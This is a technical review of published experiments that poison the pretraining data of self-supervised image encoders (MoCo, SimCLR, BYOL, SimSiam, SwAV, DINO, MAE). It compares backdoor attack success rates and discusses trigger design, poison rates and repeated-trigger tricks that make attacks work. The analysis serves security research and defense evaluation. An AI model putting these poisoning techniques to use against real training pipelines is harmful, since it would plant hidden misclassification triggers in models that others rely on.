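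The generator can meet this goal through any change that makes an encoder represent an image as the target class. It can use the poisoned images to train the encoder to associate the trigger with that class, but it can also add faint features of the class that an encoder would recognize even without poisoning. When the target was the nautilus, Sun and colleagues saw tentacle-like shapes in the trigger.

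Subtracting Chen and colleagues' corrected figures from their uncorrected ones gives the share of triggered images that clean encoders assigned to the target class. On CIFAR-10, this baseline was 86.0% for MoCo v2, 83.1% for SimCLR, 90.3% for BYOL and 81.4% for SimSiam, so poisoning added only 9 to 18 percentage points.

BYOL had the smallest gain, but its ASR started at 90.3%, so it could rise by at most 9.7 points, and it rose by 9.1. For all four methods, the poison achieved between 92% and 95% of the possible increase. These small gains therefore don't prove that the poison was weak or that BYOL was the most resistant, and BLTO's results on CIFAR-10 don't show which method is more vulnerable.

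ImageNet-100 is more informative because the baselines are lower, from 8.5% for SimSiam to 30.5% for BYOL. BYOL comes first with or without the correction, but the correction reduces its lead over the next method from 27 points to 13. BYOL's more accurate encoder may have detected the faint target-class features more easily.

Sun and colleagues tested SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam and reported attack success rates of 91.3%, 94.8% and 84.6% on CIFAR-10, and 96.5%, 99.8% and 98.6% on ImageNet-100. They poisoned 1% of the data, which on ImageNet-100 is the whole target class. For encoders without a backdoor, they list an attack success rate of about 10% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level. This contradicts the 80% to 90% that Chen and colleagues measured, unless the two groups used very different triggers or the 10% comes from images without a BLTO trigger. Dai and colleagues obtained 90.8% to 92.8%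 on CIFAR-10 across all four methods, a range too narrow to rank them even if the baselines were low.

BLTO's success against each method also varied with the choice of practice encoder. With SimSiam as the practice method, BLTO was most effective against BYOL. With SimCLR as the practice method, SimCLR had the highest ASR (91.5%) and BYOL the lowest (78.6%). Triggers that Sun and colleagues made with SimSiam, which has no negative pairs, reached 91.3% ASR against SimCLR, so the attack transferred even though the victim's method used negative pairs.

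Sun and colleagues also tried Narcissus, a trigger designed for attacks on supervised learning. It reached 73.0% against SimCLR. Against the two methods without negative pairs, it reached 58.6% for BYOL but only 3.5% for SimSiam, a difference of 55 points.

### The frequency trigger in four other studies

CTRL has been rerun more than any other attack. Li and colleagues tested it on three methods, and *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reused the same kind of trigger and added MoCo. The table gives the ASR in percent at a poison rate of 1%.

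| Study | Dataset | MoCo | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | – | 85.3 | 61.9 | 74.9 |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-100 | – | 68.8 | 42.3 | 83.9 |
| Li and colleagues, 2022 | ImageNet-100 | – | 20.4 | 37.9 | 39.2 |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-10 | 89.1 | 98.3 | 61.5 | – |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | CIFAR-100 | 88.8 | 98.1 | 82.5 | – |
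| Li and colleagues, 2023 | ImageNet-100 | 48.1 | 42.4 | 45.1 | – |
| Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | – | 32.2 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | – | 53.5 | 85.7 | 65.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | ImageNet-100 | – | 46.6 | 43.2 | 35.6 |
| Dai and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | about 10 | 97.9 | about 66 | 93.2 |

In the 2022 study, the attack success rate with clean encoders was 10% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and below 2% on the other two datasets, so the poison caused nearly all of the attack's success.

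SimCLR had a higher ASR than BYOL on CIFAR-10 in all four studies, and Chen and colleagues found the same. This is one of the few orderings that every group reproduced. Negative pairs don't explain it well, though, because the other methods don't fit the pattern. SimSiam, which doesn't use negative pairs, had an ASR close to SimCLR's in Dai and colleagues' results and slightly higher than SimCLR's in Sun and colleagues' results. MoCo, which does use them, had an ASR of 89.1% in one study and at chance level in another.

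The ordering also doesn't hold on other datasets. On ImageNet-100, Li and colleagues found in 2022 that SimCLR was the least vulnerable of the three methods, whereas Sun and colleagues found it the most vulnerable. On CIFAR-100, BYOL had the lowest ASR in the 2022 study and the highest in Sun and colleagues' results. Dai and colleagues saw almost no effect on ImageNet-100 for any method, as did Chen and colleagues, who included blurring in pretraining.

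Sun and colleagues attribute their lower CIFAR-10 figures to better pretraining. Their encoders classified about 90% of ordinary images correctly, compared with about 80% in the 2022 study. But on ImageNet-100, their SimCLR encoder was also more accurate (71% compared with 42%), and its ASR was more than twice as high. The ImageNet-100 tests also differed in that Li and colleagues shrank the images to 64 × 64 pixels and used a ResNet-18, while Sun and colleagues used the larger ResNet-34.

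Even a minor decision by the attacker can reverse the ranking. The attacker has to choose which target-class pictures will carry the trigger, and Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing them on CIFAR-10 in 2022:

| Pictures that carry the trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.3 | 61.9 | 74.9 |
| Closest to the center of the class | 57.1 | 47.4 | 67.9 |
| Spread across the class | 31.2 | 52.6 | 40.4 |

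Each row has a different method at the top. With the same trigger, dataset and poison rate, BYOL was the least vulnerable with random pictures and the most vulnerable with pictures spread across the class. A ranking based on one version of an attack is therefore weak evidence of how vulnerable the pretraining methods are relative to each other.

### How well the BYOL and MoCo v2 result holds up

The original finding that the plain patch works better against BYOL than against MoCo v2 has held up better than most. In the rerun by Tejankar and colleagues, BYOL again averaged about three times as many false positives as MoCo v2, and it had more on nine of the ten targets. Accuracy on triggered images was 25 points lower for the poisoned BYOL encoder than for the clean one, but only 5.5 points lower for MoCo v2. Including the result from Chen and colleagues (70.2% and 50.9%), the patch has worked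 better against BYOL in three experiments on ImageNet-100.

The three experiments are not independent, because Tejankar and colleagues trained both methods with the original code, and Chen and colleagues copied most of its settings. The BYOL encoder was also much more accurate on ordinary images in all three, by 11.5, 16.5 and 12.4 points respectively. The experiments show that BYOL is more vulnerable under this recipe, but they can't show whether the missing negative pairs are the cause.

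Tejankar and colleagues also tested MoCo v3, a later version of MoCo that still uses negative pairs, on a ViT-B, and the result points to other causes. MoCo v3 averaged 1,709 false positives, an ASR of 34.5%, which is much closer to BYOL's 42.0% than to MoCo v2's 14.2%. Its accuracy on ordinary images was 70.6%, higher than BYOL's. Both the method and the network changed, so it isn't clear which raised the ASR, but an encoder trained with negative pairs can evidently be very vulnerable to the plain patch.

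SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam have no consistent order of vulnerability to the plain patch across studies. On CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 1%, Li and colleagues measured in 2022 an attack success rate (ASR) of 33.2% for SimCLR, 46.2% for BYOL and 53.1% for SimSiam. Sun and colleagues, with the same dataset and rate, found the reverse order, at 20.8%, 17.0% and 12.9%. On ImageNet-100, SimCLR had the highest ASR of the three in Li and colleagues' study, at 10.2%, but the lowest in Sun and colleagues' study, at 6.2%.

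The absolute numbers for a single method vary just as widely. For BYOL on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues reported 17% with the plain patch, Dai and colleagues and Chen and colleagues each reported about 40%, and Tejankar and colleagues reported 61.9%. The number of poisoned images and the target class account for some of this, but the range is wider than most of the gaps between methods within one study.

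Noisy Alignment was the strongest attack in most of these tests, and the ranking of pretraining methods by their vulnerability to it also varies between studies. On ImageNet-100, Dai and colleagues found an ASR close to 100% for SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam and about 85% for MoCo v2, the lowest of the four. Chen and colleagues also found about 85% for MoCo v2, but this was the second-highest ASR in their experiments because SimCLR and BYOL reached only 65% and 71%.

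### What happens when the negatives themselves change

Self-supervised methods differ in their predictor, optimizer and much else besides negative pairs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the negatives. A more direct approach is to vary the number or weight of negatives in SimCLR.

In SimCLR, the batch size sets the number of negatives. Sun and colleagues ran BLTO against SimCLR with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 images, which give each view 510, 1,022 and 2,046 negatives, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 90.9%, 91.3% and 89.4%. BLTO's triggers may work partly without poison, so this test could miss a moderate effect of the number of negatives. In 2022, Li and colleagues varied the batch size for CTRL from 128 to 512 and found that the attack generally succeeded more often with larger batches. They suggest that SimCLR gains more from large batches because its loss uses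 both positive and negative pairs, which would mean that the additional negatives helped the attacker.

The temperature sets how strongly the negatives count. At low temperatures, SimCLR's loss pushes hardest against the views that look most alike, which for a poisoned image can include other poisoned images. Sun and colleagues reported that BLTO's ASR against SimCLR was 81.9% at a temperature of 0.8, 26.8% at 0.5, 12.2% at 0.2 and 10.2% at 0.1, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. This drop suggests that negative pairs can block a backdoor, but the paper's main result for SimCLR is 91.3%, higher than at any of the four temperatures, and its opening experiment with BLTO used a temperature of 0.2. Until someone repeats the test with other triggers, the drop is only a reason to suspect an effect.

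In one experiment, Chen and colleagues removed much of the variation between attacks by giving the attacker control of the training batches, so that the loss treated a triggered image and a target-class image as two views of the same picture. This goes beyond data poisoning, but it shows how each method responds when it reliably receives the pairs an attacker wants. On ImageNet-100, the ASR was 97.3% for MoCo v2, 97.7% for SimCLR, 98.5% for BYOL and 96.1% for SimSiam. On CIFAR-10, it ranged from 69.3% to 79.5%, with MoCo v2 and SimCLR, which both use negative pairs, at the two ends.

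Leaving out negative pairs therefore doesn't reliably make an encoder more vulnerable to a patch or frequency trigger. It may still have a smaller effect, but nobody has isolated it. Removing the negative pairs from SimCLR would make the encoder collapse, so any working alternative has to change something else as well. The published rankings give no good security reason to prefer one of these four methods for its negative pairs.

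## What is known about poisoning DINO-style self-distillation?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons the pretraining data of DINO or its successors, although researchers have repeatedly attacked BYOL, DINO's closest relative among the methods above. The nearest test is an attack on SwAV, an older method that uses the same type of loss and the same way of cropping images as DINO. Any further conclusions about DINO's vulnerability have to be inferred from its design.

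### How DINO trains an encoder

DINO's student and teacher have the same architecture, an encoder followed by a projection head that gives each image K scores. The K outputs have no labels, but they work roughly like categories that form during training.

Caron and colleagues begin each training step by cutting two large "global" crops from an image, each covering more than about half of it, and several small "local" crops that each cover less than half. They resize the global crops to 224 × 224 pixels and the local ones to 96 × 96. This is called multi-crop. The student processes all the crops, while the teacher processes only the global ones.

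A softmax then turns the scores into a probability distribution over the K outputs. For the teacher, it is

$$P_t^{(i)}(x) = \frac{\exp\big((g_t^{(i)}(x) - c^{(i)})/\tau_t\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big((g_t^{(k)}(x) - c^{(k)})/\tau_t\big)}$$

where *g*ₜ(*x*) is the teacher's list of scores for crop *x*, *c* is a correction called the center, and τₜ is a temperature. The student's distribution *P*ₛ has the same form but no center, and its temperature is 0.1. The loss is the cross-entropy between the two distributions, which is low when the student gives high probability to the same outputs as the teacher:

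$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{x \in G}\ \sum_{x' \in V,\ x' \neq x}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} P_t^{(i)}(x)\,\log P_s^{(i)}(x')$$

Here *G* contains the two global crops and *V* contains all crops. With ten local crops there are 22 pairs, 20 of which match a local crop to a global one. The student therefore learns to produce, from a small piece of a picture, the teacher's output for most of the picture.

Gradient descent changes only the student. The teacher follows as a moving average, on the same schedule as BYOL's target network.

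DINO prevents collapse with two operations on the teacher's scores. Centering subtracts *c*, a running average of the scores over recent batches, so that no single output can dominate for every picture. Centering alone would push the teacher toward a uniform distribution, so sharpening uses a low temperature, between 0.04 and 0.07, to concentrate the probability on a few outputs. When Caron and colleagues removed either operation, training collapsed.

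### What DINO shares with BYOL

Like BYOL, DINO has no negative pairs, takes its targets from a moving-average copy of the network and blocks gradients from flowing through them. It also uses BYOL's color changes and blurring. It differs from BYOL in its cross-entropy loss, its centering and sharpening, its local crops and its lack of a predictor.

Caron and colleagues changed these parts one at a time, training a small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on unpoisoned images.

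| Variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DINO | 76.1% |
| With a predictor added | 75.6% |
| Without local crops | 72.5% |
| With squared error instead of cross-entropy | 62.4% |
| Without the moving average | 0.1% |
| BYOL on the same network | 71.4% |

The predictor is essential to BYOL but makes little difference in DINO. Much of DINO's accuracy comes from local crops and the cross-entropy loss, which BYOL's poisoning results do not cover.

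### The masked-patch loss in DINOv2 and later models

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *iBOT*, combined self-distillation with masked-image modeling. Their method hides some patches from the student while the teacher receives the whole view. For each hidden patch, the student has to match the teacher's output distribution at that position:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MIM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, P_t(u_i)^{\mathsf{T}} \log P_s(\hat{u}_i)$$

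where *u* is the complete view, *û* is the masked one, and *m*ᵢ is 1 for a hidden patch and 0 otherwise. MAE predicts pixels, but iBOT predicts features that the teacher is still learning. It also hides far less of the picture. Half of the time it hides nothing, and otherwise it hides 10% to 50% of the patches, for an average of 15%, compared with MAE's 75%. iBOT adds this loss to DINO's, which continues to compare different views through the class token, a vector that summarizes the whole image.

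*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) scaled up this combination to 142 million pictures and a network with 1.1 billion parameters. A linear probe on its frozen features reached 86.5% on ImageNet, compared with 82.3% for iBOT. Removing the masked-patch loss lowered ImageNet accuracy by only half a point, but the score for labeling each pixel of a scene by almost three points. View matching therefore seems to matter more than the masked-patch loss for image classification, the task usually used to measure attack success rate.

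The newer DINOv3 extends the same approach and adds Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier version of the teacher. Siméoni (2025), in *DINOv3*, reports that the model's frozen features outperform specialized models on a broad range of tasks. *HERO* (2026) describes an encoder for microscope images of tissue whose final training stage combines DINO's loss, iBOT's loss and Gram anchoring. Gram anchoring works within a single view and, as *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, does not explicitly constrain how different views relate to each other. It is therefore unlikely to directly prevent an encoder from linking a trigger in one view with an object in another.

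Some of the strongest current encoders combine two of the families compared here, self-distillation and masked-image modeling. Even good poisoning results for each family separately wouldn't show how vulnerable the combination is.

### The missing experiment

Five searches of the preprint server arXiv and one general web search found no study that poisons the pretraining data of DINO, iBOT or DINOv2. The searches combined these names with terms such as "poisoning" and "backdoor". They didn't cover news or PubMed, the database of medical research, so they could have missed a test on medical images.

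Saha and colleagues tested six methods but not DINO, and later studies mostly reused the same few methods. The same gap appears in work on defenses. In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) list three main types of self-supervised pretraining: contrastive learning, contrastive learning with text, and masked autoencoders. Their detector gradually masks an image and checks whether its features change suddenly, which would suggest that the masking has disabled a trigger. They tested it on SimCLR encoders and on models that combine images with text, but not on a DINO encoder.

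### The attack on SwAV

SwAV assigns each view to learned clusters and trains the encoder to predict one view's assignment from another view. It introduced multi-crop and, like DINO, uses a cross-entropy loss. Unlike DINO, it has no moving-average teacher, and it computes assignments with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, which balances them across the batch. DINOv2 later replaced DINO's centering with this algorithm.

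Zhang and colleagues attacked SwAV with CorruptEncoder. They added 650 poisoned images (0.5% of the data) to a 100-class subset of ImageNet and trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs. They report a high attack success rate for SwAV, as for MoCo v2, SimCLR and MSF, and conclude that the attack works regardless of the pretraining method. They give MoCo v2's rate as 89.9% but show SwAV's only in a bar chart, without an exact figure.

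CorruptEncoder's success against SwAV is evidence that matching cluster-like outputs doesn't by itself prevent poisoning. It is weaker evidence about multi-crop, because Zhang and colleagues followed SwAV's official code but don't state whether they used its local crops. They also don't report the plain patch attack on SwAV, so SwAV has no equivalent of BYOL's false-positive counts. CorruptEncoder's success may also depend on the dataset, since Dai and colleagues found it ineffective on CIFAR-10 against four other methods.

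DINO and SwAV are similar enough for the result to be relevant, but they are different methods. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of this family, classifies DINO as self-distillation rather than clustering.

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also attacked SwAV, BYOL and four other methods, with an average attack success rate of 99.09%. Their attacker modifies an already trained encoder, as in BadEncoder, so this result does not show that SwAV would learn the trigger from poisoned images.

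### Attacks on released DINO encoders

Several studies attack DINO encoders after pretraining. *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (Rando, Naimi and colleagues, 2022) uses adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to make a network fail. With each color value changed by at most 3% of its range, the strongest attack reduced a DINO encoder's accuracy from 77.9% to 0%. The accuracy of a network of the same size trained with labels fell from 80.2% to 0.7%.

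These attacks exploit weaknesses an encoder already has, not a backdoor learned from poisoned data. But because of them, any future poisoning test of DINO that uses optimized triggers such as BLTO's needs a clean-encoder baseline.

Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, included DINOv2 in an attack on released encoders. The attacker trains an existing encoder on labeled images to associate a trigger with a target class, then suppresses the response before publishing the encoder. The backdoor returns when someone fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. The highest attack success rate across their tests was 97%. Downloading DINOv2 from an untrusted source is therefore risky, but the attack uses labels to add the backdoor after self-distillation is complete.

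### What DINO's design would predict

The following predictions are inferences, and no experiment has tested them on DINO.

DINO's local crops could help an attacker. Take a 50 × 50 trigger at a random position on a 224 × 224 picture, and assume that the crops are square. A crop with a side of *s* pixels contains the whole trigger with probability

$$\left(\frac{s-50}{174}\right)^2$$

A local crop that covers 20% of the picture has about an 8% chance of containing the whole trigger, so an average of 0.8 in ten such crops would contain it. The trigger would fill a quarter of the crop, compared with 5% of the full picture. If the picture shows a Rottweiler, DINO trains the student to match its output for this crop to the teacher's output for a larger crop that shows most of the dog. This could teach the encoder to associate the trigger with Rottweilers. BYOL's random crops can also produce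 such a pair, but DINO matches small crops to large ones at every step.

The same cropping could also weaken the link. A global crop that covers 60% of the picture contains the whole trigger about half the time. When it does, the student must match many local crops without the trigger to the teacher's output for a view with the trigger. This trains the encoder to give similar features whether or not the trigger is present.

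CorruptEncoder's likely effect on DINO depends on which pairs of crops create the backdoor. The attack relies on one crop containing the object and another containing the trigger. In the best layout that Zhang and colleagues found, the object fills one half of the picture and the trigger sits in the other half. A global crop larger than half of the picture can't fit inside the object's half, so the teacher never receives a view of the object alone. But every such crop includes part of the object, so a local crop with only the trigger is always trained to match a teacher output that reflects at least some of the target class. DINO should resist the attack better than two-crop methods do if the attack needs a clean view of the object, but it could be more vulnerable if partial views are enough.

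Centering probably offers little protection. In a batch of 1,024 pictures with a poison rate of 0.5%, only about five are poisoned, too few to much change the average that centering subtracts. DINOv2 also uses the KoLeo regularizer, which pushes each feature vector away from its nearest neighbor in the batch. This could separate poisoned pictures whose features have become almost identical, much as negative pairs do. The results for SimCLR and MoCo, which use negative pairs, give little reason to rely on that effect.

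The data pipeline could matter as much as the loss. Oquab and colleagues started with 1.2 billion unique web images, removed near-duplicates and kept pictures similar to those in curated collections such as ImageNet. This would probably filter out repeated copies of one poisoned picture, but different Rottweiler photographs with a small patch could still pass because they resemble ImageNet's Rottweilers. An attacker would need about 710,000 pictures to poison 0.5% of the final dataset, but it is unknown whether an attack at this scale needs that rate. DINOv3's data source is also open to attackers. Its 1.689 billion pictures come from public Instagram posts, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of encoders for ultrasound images.

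Most users also don't run the largest model. The smaller DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders were trained to reproduce the largest one's output, a process called distillation. This can remove a backdoor if the pictures used for it are clean. When Saha and colleagues distilled a poisoned MoCo v2 encoder using a clean quarter of ImageNet-100, false positives fell from 1,683 to 38. If the distillation data still contained the poisoned pictures, the smaller encoder could learn the trigger again.

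Researchers could test the cropping predictions directly by training DINO on the same poisoned pictures with and without local crops. DINO also works on a ResNet-50, and Caron and colleagues measured its ImageNet accuracy with that network at 75.3%, close to BYOL's 74.4%. Researchers could therefore compare the two methods' vulnerability using the same network and encoders of similar quality, which the existing comparisons of BYOL with MoCo v2 did not do.

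## Do masked autoencoders resist patch triggers?

In the closest available comparison, an MAE encoder resists a single small patch better than a MoCo v3 encoder does. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the MAE encoder also got three times as much fine-tuning on clean data. An attacker can sometimes overcome MAE's resistance entirely by pasting several copies of the patch on each picture.

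### MAE and MoCo v3 on the same network

Saha and colleagues counted only 82 false positives for MAE, but they used a different network and evaluation for it than for the other methods. Tejankar and colleagues trained the same network, ViT-B, with both MoCo v3 and MAE on ImageNet-100 at a poison rate of 0.5%, then fine-tuned both encoders on 1% of the labels.

The table combines results from two of their experiments. They did not present these results together, because their aim was to compare MAE with a MoCo v3 encoder protected by their own defense. "Triggered accuracy" is the share of triggered test images that the classifier still classifies correctly.

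| Poisoned encoder | Classifier | Targets | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | FP | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | Linear probe, 1% of labels | 10 | 70.6% | 46.9% | 1,709 | 34.5% |
| MoCo v3 | Fine-tuned, 1% of labels | 10 | 72.2% | 63.3% | 686 | 13.9% |
| MAE | Fine-tuned, 1% of labels | 4 | 65.7% | 53.8% | 98 | 2.0% |
| MAE | Fine-tuned, 10% of labels | 4 | 84.0% | 75.6% | 40 | 0.8% |

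When both encoders are fine-tuned on 1% of the labels, MoCo v3 has seven times as many false positives as MAE. Comparing the fine-tuned MAE with a linear probe on MoCo v3 widens the gap to more than seventeenfold. Fine-tuning therefore explains part of MAE's apparent advantage, and may also explain the rest.

The different sets of targets probably matter little. On the four targets used for MAE (Rottweiler, tabby cat, ambulance and laptop), MoCo v3 with a linear probe averaged 1,672 false positives, almost the same as its average for all ten. In the experiment by Saha and colleagues, MAE averaged 68 on the same four and 82 on all ten. If the same ratio held here, using all ten targets would raise MAE's 98 to about 120, still far below 686.

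The difference in fine-tuning is a more serious problem. Tejankar and colleagues fine-tuned MoCo v3 for 30 epochs and MAE for 90. Thirty epochs reduced MoCo v3's false positives by a factor of 2.5 compared with the linear probe. If every further 30 epochs reduced them by the same factor, MoCo v3 would have about 110 false positives after 90 epochs, close to MAE's 98. Nobody has measured this, and the decline might well level off, but the extra epochs could account for the whole gap between the two models.

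MAE's results also suggest that fine-tuning affects its vulnerability. Its false positives fell from 98 to 40 when the researchers fine-tuned it with 10% of the labels instead of 1%, which also meant ten times as many training steps per epoch. With 1% of the labels, false positives fell to 63 when the researchers altered the fine-tuning images more strongly, for example by blending them or erasing parts of them, but accuracy on ordinary images dropped by 2.6 points.

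Another difference is that the MoCo v3 classifier uses the network's class token, while the MAE classifier uses the average of the outputs for all the patches. Averaging might dilute the influence of a trigger that covers 5% of the image, but no experiment has tested this.

Poor features can't explain MAE's low number of false positives, though they might explain the low numbers for Jigsaw and RotNet. When fine-tuned on 10% of the labels, the poisoned MAE encoder classified 84% of ordinary images correctly and had only 40 false positives. There is no figure for an undefended MoCo v3 encoder fine-tuned on the same share of labels, so the comparison with MoCo v3 can't be repeated at that level.

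MAE looks less safe if the concern is mistakes in general rather than one particular wrong answer. After fine-tuning on 1% of the labels, the poisoned MAE encoder classified 53.8% of triggered images correctly, compared with 63.3% for the poisoned MoCo v3 encoder. Most of MAE's drop in accuracy probably did not come from the poison, since the patch alone lowered the accuracy of Saha and colleagues' clean MAE encoders by about nine points.

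Defending MoCo v3 also worked better than switching to MAE. Tejankar and colleagues removed suspicious images from the pretraining data and pasted pieces of other images onto the training images. After fine-tuning on 1% of the labels, the defended MoCo v3 encoder had 17 false positives and 78.2% accuracy on ordinary images, both better than the undefended MAE encoder's results. With 10% of the labels, it still had fewer false positives (11 compared with 40), while accuracy was almost equal.

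### A frozen MAE encoder and a single patch

In 2022, Shen and colleagues tested a frozen MAE encoder, which avoids the problem of fine-tuning. They pretrained MAE for 200 epochs on a 20-class subset of ImageNet with roughly 26,000 pictures. The attacker pasted 50 × 50 triggers, from the same set that Saha and colleagues used, on pictures of airplanes. The researchers then trained a linear probe on clean labeled images from each of several datasets, including STL10, which contains photographs in ten classes.

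They also tested the context autoencoder (CAE), which predicts tokenizer codes instead of pixels. They pretrained it for 100 epochs and hid 50% of each picture, compared with 75% for MAE. The table gives the ASR in percent, with the clean-encoder baseline in parentheses.

| Encoder | Test dataset | One trigger per picture | Nine triggers per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | STL10 | 28.9 (15.1) | 97.7 (17.5) |
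| MAE | CIFAR-10 | 53.0 (50.2) | 98.9 (57.0) |
| MAE | CIFAR-100 | 19.8 (4.3) | 19.4 (1.8) |
| MAE | 20 ImageNet classes | 21.4 (9.9) | 61.0 (8.1) |
| CAE | STL10 | 12.5 (11.7) | 15.7 (12.5) |
| CAE | CIFAR-10 | 26.6 (28.3) | 52.0 (34.5) |
| CAE | CIFAR-100 | 8.6 (6.1) | 14.1 (9.0) |

With one trigger per picture, poisoning raised MAE's ASR by 3 to 15 percentage points, so the backdoor works but is weak. ASR on STL10 was about 27% whether the trigger was on the airplane or in the center of the picture.

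These results are some evidence that MAE's resistance to a single patch does not come only from fine-tuning. On the 20 ImageNet classes, the poison added 11.5 points to the ASR of a frozen MAE encoder. For a frozen MoCo v3 encoder on ImageNet-100, Tejankar and colleagues measured a 34-point increase. The attack should, if anything, be easier with 20 classes than with 100, because there are fewer other classes an image could be assigned to.

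The comparison is rough, however, because Shen and colleagues did not test any joint-embedding method under the same conditions. Their MAE encoders were also much weaker than the ones people use. A linear probe on their clean encoder reached about 63% accuracy on STL10, compared with 95% for the same kind of probe on the publicly released MAE encoder. BYOL's encoders responded little to the trigger early in training and strongly later, so a better-trained MAE encoder might also learn to respond to a single patch more easily.

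### Nine copies of the trigger

Shen and colleagues suspected that MAE's masking often hides a single trigger, so they repeated the trigger on each poisoned picture. This made the attack much more effective against MAE on some datasets. With nine copies, the attack success rate on STL10 rose from 28.9% to 97.7%, while the baseline barely changed. On CIFAR-10, three copies were enough to reach 96%.

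The attack is much easier to see than the original one. Nine patches of 50 × 50 pixels cover about 45% of a 224 × 224 picture if they don't overlap, compared with 5% for one. Anyone who looked would notice them, though the attacker assumes that nobody will. Software might also detect the poisoned pictures. Shen and colleagues tested spectral signatures, a detection method that searches for outliers among the pictures' features, and the poisoned pictures had a higher average outlier score than the clean ones (7.5 compared with 4.3).

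The number of trigger copies on the test images also matters. Shen and colleagues define the ASR for images with the trigger but don't make clear how many copies each test image has. If the test images also had nine, the patches would hide almost half of what the classifier needs to recognize the true class, and the ASR would not be comparable with one measured using a single patch.

CAE's ASR on STL10 stayed near the baseline even with nine copies of the trigger, at 15.7% compared with 12.5%, although on CIFAR-10 the copies added about 17 points. CAE hides less of each picture than MAE does, so more copies should remain visible during pretraining. Its lower ASR therefore doesn't fit the idea that a method is safer the more it hides the trigger. Predicting codes instead of pixels may have helped, but CAE also trained for half as many epochs, and no experiment separates the two effects.

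### How fragile the nine-copy result is

The success of the attack on MAE depends heavily on what the trigger looks like. Shen and colleagues repeated it with three of the colored patches (numbers 10, 12 and 14 in the original set) and with a plain white square, using nine copies of the trigger in each picture. The table again gives the ASR in percent, with the baseline in parentheses.

| Trigger | STL10 | CIFAR-10 | 20 ImageNet classes |
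|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 10 | 97.7 (17.5) | 98.9 (57.0) | 61.0 (8.1) |
| Patch 12 | 98.1 (16.3) | 62.0 (53.8) | 70.8 (6.6) |
| Patch 14 | 62.7 (19.1) | 0.0 (57.6) | 0.0 (8.0) |
| White square | 7.2 (13.4) | 26.5 (34.8) | 1.9 (6.3) |

The widely quoted figure of 98.9% on CIFAR-10 comes from the most successful of the four triggers. A clean encoder already assigned 57% of the images with that trigger to the airplane class, so the poison added 42 points. It added only 8 points for patch 12 on the same dataset.

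Patch 14 had an ASR of 0% on two of the three datasets, but the poison still seems to have affected the encoder. If the encoder had learned nothing about the patch, the ASR on CIFAR-10 should have stayed near the baseline of 57.6%. Instead, the poison stopped the classifier from assigning any triggered image to the airplane class. The encoder may have linked the patch with another class, as RotNet did with its trigger in Saha and colleagues' tests, but the published figures don't include the other classes. If so, the poison damaged the encoder without producing the misclassification the attacker wanted.

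Patch 14 can be an effective trigger. When Tejankar and colleagues used it with laptop as the target class, the poisoned MoCo v3 encoder produced 2,172 false positives, more than the average for the ten targets. The MAE test used a different target class, so this result can't show that MAE and MoCo v3 respond to different kinds of patches. It does show that a single trigger is a poor basis for judging whether MAE resists patch triggers.

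The size of each patch matters too. On STL10, nine copies measuring 30 × 30 pixels gave an ASR of 25.6%, compared with 97.7% for nine copies measuring 50 × 50. Together, the small copies covered about 16% of the picture, roughly three times the area of the single large patch that also had an ASR below 30%. So total trigger area doesn't by itself determine whether the attack works.

The high poison rate is a less important weakness of the experiment, because the attack did not need an unusually large amount of poison to succeed. Shen and colleagues report a rate of 4.5% for the nine-copy attack, nine times the 0.5% in most ImageNet-100 studies. With only 20 classes, however, 4.5% is about 1,170 pictures, or 90% of the target class, while 0.5% of ImageNet-100 is about 650 pictures, or half of the class. The attack therefore used less than twice as much poison as those studies. It still reached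 95.8% on STL10 at a rate of 1.5%, which is about 390 pictures, or 30% of the class.

A more important limit is that the experiment reports results for only one target class and no repeated runs, so the variation between training runs is unknown. On CIFAR-100, nine copies did no better than one, with an ASR of 19.4% compared with 19.8%. The experiment shows that a patch-based backdoor in MAE is possible, but its percentages are not reliable estimates of how often an attacker would succeed.

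### Repeating the trigger against MoCo v3

If extra copies strengthened the attack equally against every method, we could learn little about MAE in particular from the nine-copy result. Tejankar and colleagues tested a similar attack on MoCo v3, pasting five copies on each poisoned picture so that they covered about a quarter of it. False positives rose from 1,709 to 1,997, and the ASR rose from 34.5% to 40.3%.

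Against MoCo v3, putting five triggers on each poisoned picture instead of one gave the attacker only a small gain and made the poison much easier to see. Poisoning the whole target class instead of half of it, with one trigger per picture, helped more, raising the count to 2,536, an ASR of 51.2%.

Unlike joint-embedding methods, MAE seems to be more sensitive to repeating the trigger within each picture than to the number of poisoned pictures. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, repeating the trigger turned a weak backdoor on STL10 into an almost perfect one, while poisoning two-thirds fewer pictures weakened the attack by only two points. This suggests that one patch per picture is a poor test of MAE, because that form of attack suits joint-embedding methods.

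The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this firmly. One used five copies and 100 classes, the other used nine copies and 20 classes, and their final tests used different datasets. Nobody has published a matched comparison, which would pretrain MoCo v3 and MAE on the same pictures with one, three, five and nine copies, and train a linear probe on both.

### Triggers that cover the whole picture

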